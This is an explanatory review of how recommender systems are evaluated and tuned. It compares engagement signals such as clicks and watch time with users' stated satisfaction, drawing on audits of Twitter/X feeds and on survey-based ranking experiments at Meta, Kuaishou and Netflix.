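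A rating also depends on when it is collected. In *Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues had 32 people read news on a phone. Participants rated how much they expected to like each article right after clicking on it, and how much they had liked it when they left. Experts had already sorted the articles by quality. On the readers' favourite topics, ratings of low-quality articles fell from 3.49 out of 5 before reading to 2.99 after, while those of high-quality articles fell only from 3.90 to 3.81. Ratings collected only before reading would therefore have shown a gap of 0.41 between high- and low-quality articles, half the 0.82 found afterwards.

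### Testing the test against fuller data

If researchers know what a group of users think of nearly every item, they can check whether the ordinary test picks the right models. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand did this in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026). They used 45 models from LensKit, an open-source toolkit, ranging from a plain popularity list to nearest-neighbour methods and matrix factorisation. Different training cutoffs gave 97 configurations on MovieLens and 123 on KuaiRec, a dataset from the Chinese short-video platform Kuaishou.

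They first ran the ordinary test on sparse logs and varied three design choices: the candidates (all unseen items, 1,000 random ones, or 1,000 drawn with a preference for popular items), the number of top recommendations scored (10, 20 or 100), and the definition of a success (a lower cutoff, a higher one, or a graded score). Then they scored the same configurations against dense feedback. For MovieLens, 51 users said how interested they were in watching films from a pool that several algorithms had recommended. For KuaiRec, the feedback was a table of how much of each video each user watched, covering 99.6% of the possible pairs of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos.

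Parajuli and colleagues compared the two rankings of models with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. Without ties, the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

| Dense reference | Highest τ for any sparse design | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---:|---:|
| MovieLens, "very interested", top 10 | 0.29 | about 65% |
| MovieLens, "very interested", top 100 | 0.43 | about 72% |
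| KuaiRec, watched at least 85%, top 10 | −0.17 | about 42% |
| KuaiRec, watched at least twice through, top 10 | −0.19 | about 41% |

Choosing at random would get 50% of the pairs right. On KuaiRec, every design gave a negative correlation, down to −0.59, so a developer comparing two of these models would have done better to choose the one that ranked lower in the sparse test. On MovieLens, the model with the best dense score ranked 40th under the sparse design that agreed best with the dense ranking, and no higher than 23rd under any design.

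No design was best in every case. Popularity-weighted candidates matched the dense MovieLens ranking best for short lists but matched it poorly for long ones, where using all candidates worked better. On KuaiRec, how success was defined mattered most.

Parajuli and colleagues suggest several reasons for the reversal on KuaiRec, including the use of watch ratios as if they were ratings and a split that ignores time, but they did not test them separately. Another plausible reason is that the two tests involve different tasks. In the sparse test, a model has to find the few videos, out of more than 10,000, that appear in the hidden part of a user's log. In the dense test, it has to find the videos the user watches for longest relative to their length. The model that did best on the dense test scored 0.67 on it and almost zero on the sparse test.

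Even the dense data do not measure utility. The MovieLens participants said what they would like to watch, not whether they were glad afterwards, and the KuaiRec table records only viewing. The study therefore shows that ordinary offline tests can be poor guides to people's interest and to how much of a video they watch, but it does not show how well those tests track satisfaction.

### Behaviour and an answer about the same item

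To test offline whether clicks reflect user utility, researchers need a record of what someone did with an item and a separate statement of what they thought of it. The biggest public datasets mostly lack that statement. *VK-LSVD* (2026) covers about 27,000 years of short-video viewing and includes likes and dislikes as well as watch time. The Kuaishou data in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) include clicks on "Do not recommend" and "Report". Viewers can express a judgement with these buttons, but a viewer who presses neither may still be dissatisfied.

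In some smaller studies, researchers asked users directly what they liked. In one, by Lu and colleagues, participants saw 1,920 headlines and clicked 631. They opened 36% of the low-quality articles and 31% of the high-quality ones, although they liked the low-quality ones less. The gap was wider in a week of logs from the commercial news service that had supplied the articles, with click rates of 15.4% for low-quality articles and 8.4% for high-quality ones. Independent assessors also found the low-quality headlines more persuasive. The low-quality articles are a real counterpart to item A, which drew more clicks but pleased fewer people.

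Reading time was a somewhat better guide than clicks to whether a reader liked an article. If one article that a reader liked and one that they didn't are drawn at random, reading time identifies the liked one about 62% of the time, and the share of the article read does so about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Behaviour and ratings agree more closely for short videos. In *EEG-SVRec*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) recorded 3,657 viewings of short videos by 30 students, who rated each video at the end of a session. Pressing "like" correlated at 0.56 with rated interest and 0.51 with how positive the video made them feel. The percentage of the video watched correlated at 0.52 with interest. Squaring these figures suggests that either behaviour accounts for between a quarter and a third of the variation in the ratings, which is useful but leaves most of it unexplained. The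 ratings also describe only how a video felt within the hour.

Kuaishou asks its users, "Are you satisfied with this video?" In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that people who answered "satisfied" also engaged with the video more than they usually did, and that "dissatisfied" viewers engaged less. They take this as evidence that the questionnaire is valid. But the comparison uses averages, so it does not show how often answers and engagement conflict on a particular video, which is when a questionnaire adds something. The sample is also narrow. The question accompanies about 0.5% of views, fewer than 2% of people respond, and viewers who leave at once never see it because it appears only after seven seconds or half the video.

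### Removing everything from a click except the click

Platforms can also try to correct the behavioural data itself. In *Mend the Measurement Gap*, Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026) observe that the same watch time on YouTube Shorts can reflect enjoyment, passive watching or inattention. Their model estimates expected engagement from the video's length, the user's habits and the session alone. It then infers a hidden "value" from the variation in watch time, likes, dislikes and survey answers that those factors don't explain. Chang and colleagues specify that this value is not long-term value to the user.

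Netflix's framework, described in *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026), goes further in separating the causes of views. Raw views reflect a title's appeal, but also its position on the page, the size of its audience and the recommender's decisions. Guo, Tong and colleagues use randomised traffic and inverse propensity scoring to correct for how often the system chose each title, and they compare titles in the same position. They then estimate how much engagement Netflix would lose if it removed a title and the recommender substituted the next best one. By this measure, a title that many people click contributes little if its replacement would do almost as well.

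For systems that select items in several stages, they split this quantity in two:

incrementality = irreplaceability × universality.

Irreplaceability is the engagement that an item adds when it is eligible, and universality is the share of sessions in which it is eligible. A hypothetical niche title that adds 4 clicks per 100 eligible sessions, but is eligible in only 5% of sessions, contributes 0.2 clicks per 100 sessions overall. A broad title that adds 0.5 clicks per 100 eligible sessions and is eligible in 80% of sessions contributes 0.4, twice as much overall, even though the niche title adds eight times as much when it is eligible.

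Guo and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of 11 live experiments in which Netflix removed rows of titles from its homepage. The estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the measured effects on engagement. This strongly supports the method and means Netflix's curators can judge many rows without running a new experiment. The method requires randomised traffic and at least 100 observations per row.

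The outcome in those experiments was still engagement, so even a perfect version of the method could favour an item that leaves fewer people satisfied. Suppose a platform removes item A, item B takes its place, and clicks fall from 30 to 20 per 100 people. A's incrementality is +10 clicks, which gives the platform good reason to keep it. But removing A also raises the number of people who are glad afterwards from 6 to 15, so A's incrementality in satisfied people is −9.

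The formula would work just as well with answers to a satisfaction question in place of clicks, but it is hard to collect enough answers. At Kuaishou's rates, fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer, so getting 100 answers about a single row would take more than a million views.

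## Audits and surveys of people who use engagement-ranked feeds

Platform logs rarely include users' opinions of their feeds. Outside researchers can collect these opinions by recruiting users, copying the posts in their feeds and asking them about each one.

### The 2023 audit of Twitter

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, used this method to compare the engagement-ranked feed on Twitter (now X) with a newest-first list of posts from the accounts each person followed. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American adults through CloudResearch Connect, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use Twitter at least a few times a week and follow at least 50 accounts.

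Each participant installed a browser extension that copied the first ten posts of their ranked feed while an overlay kept them from seeing the posts early. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts that participant followed. They left out advertisements. On average, the two lists had about two posts in common.

Participants then rated the posts from both lists, mixed together in random order. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, and how the post made them feel. For political posts, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the opposing side and how the post changed their view of each side. For every post, they said whether they wanted to see others like it on Twitter (yes, no or indifferent), which was recorded as their stated preference.

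People could take part in up to four rounds. Milli and colleagues had 1,730 pairs of lists left after discarding responses that failed attention checks. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Because everyone rated both lists, differences between people cannot explain the results.

### Political posts and all posts

The ranked feed showed angrier posts than the newest-first list, but its effect on stated preference depended on the kind of post. The first three rows of the table give the effect of ranking in standard deviations (SD) of participants' average scores. The remaining rows give the change from the newest-first list to the ranked feed.

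| Measure | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |
| Stated preference | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |
| Posts with an angry author | 18% → 26% | 52% → 62% |
| Posts that readers wanted | 63% → 65% | 60% → 56% |
| Posts that readers did not want | 13% → 13% | 16% → 22% |

The effect of 0.47 SD is a small change on the rating scale. The average rating rose from 0.35 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 (not at all angry) to 4 (extremely angry). The standard deviation is small because it measures how much people's averages over a whole list differ, and those averages vary less than ratings of single posts.

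Ranking also raised hostility to the other side by 0.24 SD, and the share of political posts that expressed it rose from 37% to 44%. The ranked posts gave readers a worse view of the other side (−0.17 SD) and a slightly better view of their own (+0.08 SD). They also made readers a little happier (+0.12 SD).

Over all posts, the engagement ranking matched people's stated preferences very slightly better than the newest-first list did. People wanted its political posts less than those in the newest-first list, although they still wanted more than half of them. The two lists contained similar numbers of political posts, so the ranking must have done better on the non-political ones. The audit therefore doesn't support the claim that engagement ranking generally fills feeds with unwanted posts. Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so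 a developer who looked only at time spent would have missed the problem with political posts.

Some of the fall in stated preference may reflect a dislike of opposing views rather than anger. Left-leaning participants made up 77% of the sample, and ranking raised the right's share of the political posts they saw from 8% to 16%.

Factors other than engagement prediction may also have shaped the ranking. Posts by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared 1,387 times in the ranked lists, filling about 8% of the places, compared with 151 times in the newest-first lists. During the study, the newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's posts, which Musk denied.

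The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated posts they might normally have scrolled past. The ranked feed had already influenced whom they followed, so the newest-first list only partly reflected their own choices. The changes in political feeling may be short-lived. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on polarisation.

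### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the ratings to simulate a different feed. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty posts as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no". They then kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. In a variant, they broke ties in favour of posts without hostility to the other side. The table shows how each ranking differs from the newest-first list, in standard deviations.

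| Outcome | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, ties broken against hostility |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | +0.44 | +0.49 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Stated preference, all posts | +0.06 | +1.1 | +1.1 |

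The gain of 1.1 SD is an upper limit for this pool of posts, because the simulation ranks posts by the same answers used to measure the gain. A real platform would have to predict those answers and would make mistakes. The differences in anger and hostility are more informative, since the ranking did not use them directly.

A drawback of ranking by stated preference is that it may favour posts that agree with the reader. Almost all of the reduction in hostility, compared with the engagement feed, came from removing posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Milli and colleagues contrast this with work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion and found that stated-preference ranking reduced exposure to people's own group. People may favour their political side deliberately as well as on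 impulse.

The size of the pool may have made this drawback look larger, because engagement ranking had chosen about half the posts, and civil posts from the other side may have been scarce among them. The tie-breaking variant shows that ranking by a three-point answer can also serve other aims. Participants wanted nearly two thirds of the posts, so more than ten often tied for the ten places. Choosing the less hostile of the tied posts did not lower stated preference, and according to Milli and colleagues it avoided the extra exposure to the reader's own side.

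### Later audits of X

The platform's name, rules and code have changed since February 2023, but later audits have found similar patterns. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes an audit with 1,120 synthetic accounts on X during the 2024 US election. Toxic posts were 39% more common in the "For You" feed than in the chronological "Following" feed, and polarising posts were 32% more common. Bekavac and Mayer cite another audit from that election, in which the default feeds of new accounts leaned right. Researchers can control what synthetic accounts follow and click, but these accounts have no preferences of their own, so such audits cannot show whether a feed serves its reader.

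In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared X's feed with what users say they value. The study appeared in August 2026 but uses data from September and October 2024. The researchers recruited 715 American users, copied both of their feeds with a browser extension, and had them fill in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism. A language model trained on human judgements identified the values each post expressed.

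Epstein and colleagues estimated how strongly the algorithm promoted posts expressing each value, out of all the posts by accounts a person followed. They then compared the order of these estimates with each participant's own ranking of the values. The values expressed in posts from followed accounts correlated moderately with participants' rankings (0.30), but the values the algorithm promoted correlated negatively with those rankings (−0.15).

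| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---:|---:|
| Values the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a replication | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Values in posts the user liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

Replies are a possible cause. People often reply to posts they object to, and X's 2023 document gave a reply the weight of 27 likes. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement in the study, but if all the rest had been likes, replies would still have supplied about two thirds of the weighted total. An algorithm that learned from this total could show people more posts they object to, which could prompt more replies.

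The study did not test this mechanism, and the evidence for it is limited. The researchers had value labels for only 961 acts of engagement by 149 people, which implies that about 65 were replies. Epstein told Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, that the reason for the partisan gap is unclear and that X may simply have more right-wing content.

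A mismatch in values is also weaker evidence of harm than an unwanted post, because someone who values tolerance may want to read about intolerance. The estimates of what the algorithm promoted are averages across the sample, so they show how well the algorithm's average behaviour suits each user, not how well X personalises.

X's algorithm may have changed since then. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, has said that the company adjusted the algorithm after the study came out and cut ragebait recommendations by a factor of ten, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*斯坦福大学研究*, 2026). None of the audits described here tests that claim.

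### Relevant items and regretted sessions

Questions about single posts can miss harm that builds up over a session. In interviews for *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of regretted social media sessions, some participants knew they had scrolled longer than they intended but kept going, one of them despite a deadline. Others noticed only afterwards how much time had passed.

This may affect people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) more than others. Khan, Knijnenburg and Dixon interviewed six users with ADHD and developed a theory that personalised recommendations worsen existing difficulties with self-regulation, which then damage people's relationships. *r/ADHD* (2026), a study of posts on an online forum, describes people who try one time-management app after another and blame themselves when each stops working. One complained that a focus timer mostly showed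 how much time they had wasted.

A relevance measure could miss such a difference. Suppose that, in an invented survey, people with and without ADHD both rate their recommendations 5.5 out of 7 for relevance, but 45% of the first group and 20% of the second often regret their sessions. A relevance benchmark would give the system the same score for both groups. The answers would be consistent, because relevance describes how well an item matches a person's interests, while regret also depends on how many items they watched and what they would otherwise have done. In Kleinberg and colleagues' two-system model, two people can likewise value every item equally but differ in how easily they stop. Predicting interest more accurately would not remove the difference, and could increase it if it made stopping harder.

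Such a survey would not show that the recommender caused the extra regret. People with ADHD might lose track of time just as often with books or video games. They might also judge the same lost hour more harshly than other people do, as the self-blame on the forum suggests. People who lose track of time are also likely to be inaccurate when they report how much of it they spent.

Random assignment would separate these explanations. Researchers could give half of each group a personalised feed and the other half a chronological one, then compare the effect of personalisation between groups. If regret was 30% on the chronological feed and 45% on the personalised one among people with ADHD, and 18% and 20% among people without it, personalisation would add 15 points for people with ADHD and 2 points for the others. The 12-point gap between the groups on the chronological feed could not be due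 to personalisation.

### Recommending what people ideally want to read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, assigned recommendations at random. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained models to predict both answers for ten of the articles from a person's answers about the other 42.

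In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants said how likely they were to read each of the 42 articles now or save it for later. The researchers then recommended one of the ten remaining articles. Depending on the group, this was the article the person would actually most want to read, the one they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. Participants chose between the recommended article and a random one, but everyone then had to read the recommended article, so that differences in who chose it would not distort the later ratings.

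Both personalised versions beat random recommendations on every measure. The comparison between them covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles:

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
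| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The system that scored higher on clicks and enjoyment therefore scored lower on how well off people felt. The models also favoured different articles: the ideal-preference model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, for example, and the actual-preference model was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal. The groups differed only by chance and in which article they received, so the result is strong evidence that the choice of target matters.

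The size of the benefit is less certain. The researchers chose the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal preferences for them differed so much. Even so, the two models would have made the same recommendation to about half the people in the training sample.

Compulsory reading also affects the comparison, because on a real platform people who don't click get nothing from the article. If a rating of 1, the lowest on the scale, means no benefit, and the average ratings hold for people who would have clicked, then multiplying click rate by average benefit gives 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16 points per recommendation for the ideal-preference system and 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14 for the actual-preference system. The ideal-preference system's lower click rate cancels almost all of its advantage. A platform that adopted ideal preferences would therefore need to make the articles easier to start reading,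 or mix them with articles chosen by actual preferences.

People can also state their ideals more directly. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments with 141 and 250 participants, who set how much weight their feed gave to different values. The resulting feeds reflected the values people chose and differed substantially from engagement-ranked ones. This shows that people can use such controls, but not that the new feeds left them better off.

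### The objection that people misreport what they want

Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their survey answers, because respondents may describe the reader they would like to be, say what they think researchers hope to hear, or misremember how an evening online felt. On this view, someone who says they want foreign news but clicks on celebrity gossip prefers the gossip, and their answer reflects only their self-image.

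Memory is a serious problem for surveys about past sessions, but much less so for the Twitter audit, in which participants answered with each post in front of them. Bias from participants' self-image is harder to rule out. A general tendency to say "yes" or "no" would affect both lists and largely cancel out, so to distort the comparison much, self-image would have to affect answers about the kinds of post that ranking favours more than answers about other posts.

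People may secretly want angry political posts but reject them to appear reasonable. If each "yes" counts as 1 and each "no" as −1, the ranked list scored 34 per 100 political posts and the newest-first list scored 44. The ranked list also had ten more angry posts per 100. For an equal bias against every angry post to explain the whole gap, it would have to lower each post's score by about one point, or about 60 points in total for the 62 angry posts in the ranked list. Changing every "no" and "indifferent" in that list to "yes" would add only 66 points, so nearly all the unfavourable answers would have to be false. A smaller bias could still explain the gap if it applied only to the most extreme posts.

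The answers were not especially flattering either. Participants who wanted to look fair-minded could have asked for more posts from the other side and fewer attacks on it, but ranking by their answers produced fewer posts from the other side and about as many attacks on it. Some people may be proud of their loyalty to one side, though.

Khambatta and colleagues' experiment answers part of the objection. Its main participants never had to say what they ideally wanted, so they had no earlier statement to live up to when they rated the article. They also said they enjoyed the ideal-preference articles less. But when participants said an article made them better off, they may still have been judging how it fit their self-image, and they only said what they would pay, without actually paying. A longer trial could charge people real money for the service, or check months later whether readers of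 the finance tips had saved any.

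## Platform experiments that add survey answers to ranking

Khambatta and colleagues asked each participant about 42 articles before recommending one. A large video platform has to rank everything but can ask about only a tiny share of what people watch. Unlike outside researchers, though, it can test a new ranking on millions of people in their ordinary feeds.

Facebook has used people's opinions in ranking for years. Tech.co's *Facebook's New Algorithm Tweak Ranks for "Informative Stories"* describes an early signal based on the ratings that members of a "Feed Quality Program" gave to stories in their own feeds. In 2021 the company said it would use direct feedback more widely, according to Nieman Lab's *Facebook is going to ask you more often what you want*.

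### Turning a few answers into a score for every video

The platform shows a one-question survey after a small random sample of views. It then trains a small model to predict the answers from information it has about every view, such as the main ranking model's estimates of how likely the user is to like, share or finish the video. The small model can predict an answer for any user and video, so the platform can add the prediction to the ranking formula as another weighted term.

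If two videos have identical inputs, the model gives them the same estimated survey answer, however differently people feel about them.

Platforms can't simply survey users more often, because people who see too many questionnaires answer less, and the answers they give when tired add little. *Scaling Articulated Rationales for MLLM-based Recommendation* (2026) tested showing its questionnaire with probabilities from 1% to 20% and chose 5%. It also rewarded users for answering, which made them more willing to do so.

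People who answer a survey differ from those who don't, and weighting can correct part of the resulting bias. Suppose 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users see a survey question. Among heavy users, 4% answer, 60% of them favourably. Among light users, 1% answer, 30% of them favourably. Overall, 27 of the 50 answers are favourable, or 54%. Weighting each answer by one divided by its group's response rate gives both groups equal influence and lowers the estimate to 45%. But if annoyed heavy users ignore the survey more often than contented ones, the 60% is too high, and weighting by usage won't correct it.

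*USM* (2024) describes an earlier survey model with a bias correction. After the model launched, user reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the rate of "inappropriate" survey answers by 2.06%.

### Meta's interest survey for Facebook Reels

In January 2026, Meta described a model of this kind for Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. Meta asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. It reduces the answers to two classes to cut noise, and weights them to correct for sampling and non-response. Using two classes makes the model simpler but discards information. If 4 and 5 both count as a match, a feed of 4s looks as good as a feed of 5s.

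The User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model is a thin layer on top of the main ranking model. It uses the main model's predictions and some new features that describe the user's behaviour and the video to predict the probability of a favourable survey answer.

Meta adds this output as an input to the final formula in late-stage ranking, which modestly boosts videos with high predicted interest and lowers those with low predicted interest. Meta also uses it in retrieval, the early pass that picks the candidates. It uses the output to reorder each user's inferred interests, and it trains some retrieval models to reproduce the late-stage UTIS scores. Changing retrieval is important for niche videos, because the ranker can't promote a video that retrieval didn't pick.

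Meta compared UTIS offline with an earlier heuristic, a rule for guessing whether a video matched someone's interests. Three measures describe the result. Precision is the share of the videos labelled as matches that users also rated as matches. Recall is the share of users' actual matches that the method found. Accuracy is the share of all labels that were right. Together, Meta's figures for these measures imply that users rated about 39% of the test videos as matches, which makes it possible to reconstruct the counts:

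| Per 1,000 survey answers | Earlier heuristic | UTIS |
|---|---:|---:|
| Videos that users rated as matches | 393 | 393 |
| Videos the method labelled as matches | 369 | 411 |
| Labelled matches that users agreed with | 178 | 260 |
| Matches the method missed | 215 | 133 |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |

The heuristic identified matches poorly. Labelling videos at random would have given a precision of 39%, and labelling every video "no match" would have given an accuracy of 61%, slightly better than the heuristic's. UTIS is clearly better, although more than a third of the videos it labels as matches are not matches.

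The 48.3% is the precision of the old heuristic, meaning how often the videos it labelled as matches were matches. Social Media Today took it to describe the feed itself, reporting that Meta's recommendations had achieved only "48.3% alignment with true user interests" and that this had risen to more than 70%. The "more than 70%" is accuracy, a different measure; precision rose to 63.2%. Users rated an implied 39% of videos as matches. That share is the same in both columns because a better labelling method does not change what people have already watched, and it depends on Meta's weighting and on the cutoff between a match and a non-match.

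In live tests on more than 10 million users, changing the ranking raised high survey ratings by 5.4% and reduced low ones by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Facebook's content rules fell by 0.34%. If the 5.4% is a relative change from a base of 39%, about two more videos in every hundred matched the viewer's interests. This is a real improvement in survey answers, but most of the videos that did not match before still would not.

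### Inferring value from one trusted signal

A platform can also estimate value without a survey if it trusts one signal that people give deliberately. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, developed a method for this and fitted it to three days of data on notifications that recommended tweets to Twitter users. They chose the "See less often" button on these notifications as their "anchor" and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. They treated value as a hidden yes-or-no variable and inferred its probability from the user's other behaviour.

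Write A for a press of the button and B for some other behaviour, such as a reply. Since every press comes from a notification that the user did not value, the laws of probability give

P(not valued | B) = P(A | B) / P(A | not valued, B).

In an invented example, Twitter sends 1,000 notifications, and the researchers assume that users value half of them. Users click 300 and reply to 100 of those. They press "See less often" on 50, which is 10% of the 500 they don't value. Of these presses, 24 are on clicked notifications, including 2 on notifications that also got a reply. If the 10% rate also held among clicked notifications, 24 presses would imply that users did not value 240 of the 300 they clicked. Users would then value only 20% of clicked notifications, compared with 50% of all notifications, so a click would count as evidence against value.

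The mistake is to assume that clicking doesn't affect whether people press the button. People often open a notification to find out whether they want it, and can then press the button with more confidence. To allow for this, Milli and colleagues used notifications that Twitter had sent at random, and assumed that users valued none of them. If users clicked 24% of the random notifications, they would also have clicked 120 of the 500 unvalued notifications in the example. The 24 presses on those 120 notifications give a press rate of 20%.

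| Behaviour | Notifications | Button presses | Valued, if the press rate is 10% | Valued, if the rate after a click is 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Click | 300 | 24 | 20% | 60% |
| Reply | 100 | 2 | 80% | 90% |

The real model showed the same pattern. Without a link from clicking and opening to the button, most behaviours lowered the estimated probability that the user valued the notification. The estimate was 0.32 after a click and 0.57 after a reply. With the link, it was 0.65 after a click and 0.93 after a reply. The model also captured combinations of behaviours that a weighted sum would miss. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had entered by opening the notification on their phone (0.91), but not if they had clicked it in the notifications tab (0.64), since they were already in the app. The probabilities depend on the assumption that users value half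 the notifications, so the order of the behaviours is more informative than the values themselves.

The method has a weakness related to items A and B. It attributes the difference in clicks between random and algorithmically chosen notifications to value. Milli and colleagues warn that an algorithm optimised for clicks may get more of them for other reasons. In the example, if the rise from 24% to 30% came entirely from more tempting wording, the method would still count it as value.

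The high score for replies is also doubtful. The paper mentions that people reply to posts out of anger, and Epstein and colleagues later found almost no correlation between users' own values and the values in posts they replied to. Someone who has just written an angry reply may not press the button. If users pressed it on only 5% of the unvalued notifications they replied to, the 2 presses in the example would imply 40 unvalued notifications, and the share valued would fall from 90% to 60%.

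Milli and colleagues reported no engagement results, arguing that a measure meant to differ from engagement can't be judged by it. The standards they used, from educational and psychological testing, call for evidence on whether the recorded behaviours can capture value at all, whether people act for the reasons assumed, whether the inferred pattern makes sense, whether the measure agrees with outside evidence such as surveys, and what happens once the platform uses it. They tested only whether the inferred pattern makes sense, so the paper offers a reasoned way to weigh signals but no evidence yet that the resulting scores match what users would say.

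### A video ranker trained on questionnaires

Li and colleagues at Kuaishou used answers to their satisfaction questionnaire to train the ranking model directly. Users can answer "Satisfied", "Dissatisfied" or "Uncertain", so those who are unsure don't have to guess. Answers are so rare that the behavioural data would outweigh them if a single network learned from all the data at once.

Their system, EASQ, therefore has two branches. The main network learns from behaviour, and a small add-on learns from questionnaires. The add-on uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts a large network with relatively few extra parameters. Each branch can use the other's output, but the ordinary training of one doesn't alter the other.

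A further step carries the answers into the main score. The researchers form pairs from a video x⁺ that a user preferred in the questionnaires and a video x⁻ that the user liked less. They adapt direct preference optimisation, a method for training language models on human comparisons, and adjust the main network to reduce

loss = −log σ(β[log(y⁺/y⁻) − log(s⁺/s⁻)]).

Here y is the main network's score for a video, s is the questionnaire branch's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the main network scores x⁺ further above x⁻, and the adjustment is stronger when the main network separates the two videos less than the questionnaire branch does. With β at 0.1, the paper's setting, this effect on the adjustment's strength is small. If the main network scores x⁺ at 0.5 and x⁻ at 0.6, the wrong way round, and the questionnaire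 branch scores them at 0.7 and 0.3, the adjustment is only about 5% stronger than if both had separated the videos equally. The users' answers therefore determine nearly all of the adjustment. Only the main score ranks videos in the live app.

In the offline test, Li and colleagues used questionnaire answers to decide which videos should rank higher, so the test measures something closer to utility than a test on clicks does. EASQ reached an NDCG over the first five positions of 0.373 and 0.378 in two parts of the app, compared with 0.358 and 0.356 for SAQRec, an earlier model. All four models in the comparison learned from questionnaires, so the gain shows that EASQ's design uses the answers better than the other models do, but not how much using answers helps in the first place. Removing the LoRA add-on reduced performance more than removing any other part the researchers tested. Giving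 more weight to the preference pairs improved the ranking up to a point, then made it worse.

The live test ran for seven days on 5.1% of traffic and compared the production model with and without EASQ:

| Measure | First part of the app | Second part of the app |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
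| Likes | +0.50% | +0.24% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |
| Seven-day retention measure | +0.042% | +0.043% |

The changes are all in the desired direction but much smaller than Meta's, perhaps partly because the production model was already strong. Forwarding rose more than satisfaction. A week is too short to show whether people get tired of the new selection.

Kuaishou does not survey viewers who leave a video at once, so its satisfaction rate can rise even when fewer videos satisfy viewers. For example, two rankers might each show 100 videos. With the first, viewers leave 20 at once and are satisfied with 60 of the other 80, a satisfaction rate of 75%. With the second, they leave 40 at once and are satisfied with 48 of the other 60, a rate of 80%. The rise in watch time at Kuaishou makes a shift of this size unlikely.

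### The survey as a new proxy

Meta and Kuaishou each trained a ranker on answers to a survey question, then used the same question to measure its success. Users who saw the new ranking gave fresh answers and could have answered less favourably, so the tests are not circular. They are good evidence that a platform can use sparse survey answers to change what millions of people say about their videos. But the answers are themselves a proxy for utility. If people tend to rate familiar subjects as matching their interests, a ranker trained on those ratings will favour familiar subjects, and its score will rise whether or not people benefit from seeing more of them.

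The wording of the survey question also determines what the platform optimises. A video about a celebrity can match someone's interests and still seem a waste of their time. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three questions on a video feed, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each from 18 countries. Meta, where the researchers work, asked some users how well a video matched their interests, others whether it was worth their time, and others how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The survey could follow any video, including one the user had skipped, which avoids the problem with Kuaishou's rule.

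Answers about returning correlated at 0.63 with answers about whether content was "worth your time" and at 0.58 with answers about interests. These figures compare users' average answers within types of content. For videos on learning, motivation or do-it-yourself, the correlation was stronger with "worth your time" (0.69) than with interests (0.55). For videos on celebrities, fashion and technology, it was stronger with interests (0.65) than with "worth your time" (0.51). A platform that changed the survey question it used in ranking would therefore probably also change the mix of subjects it promoted.

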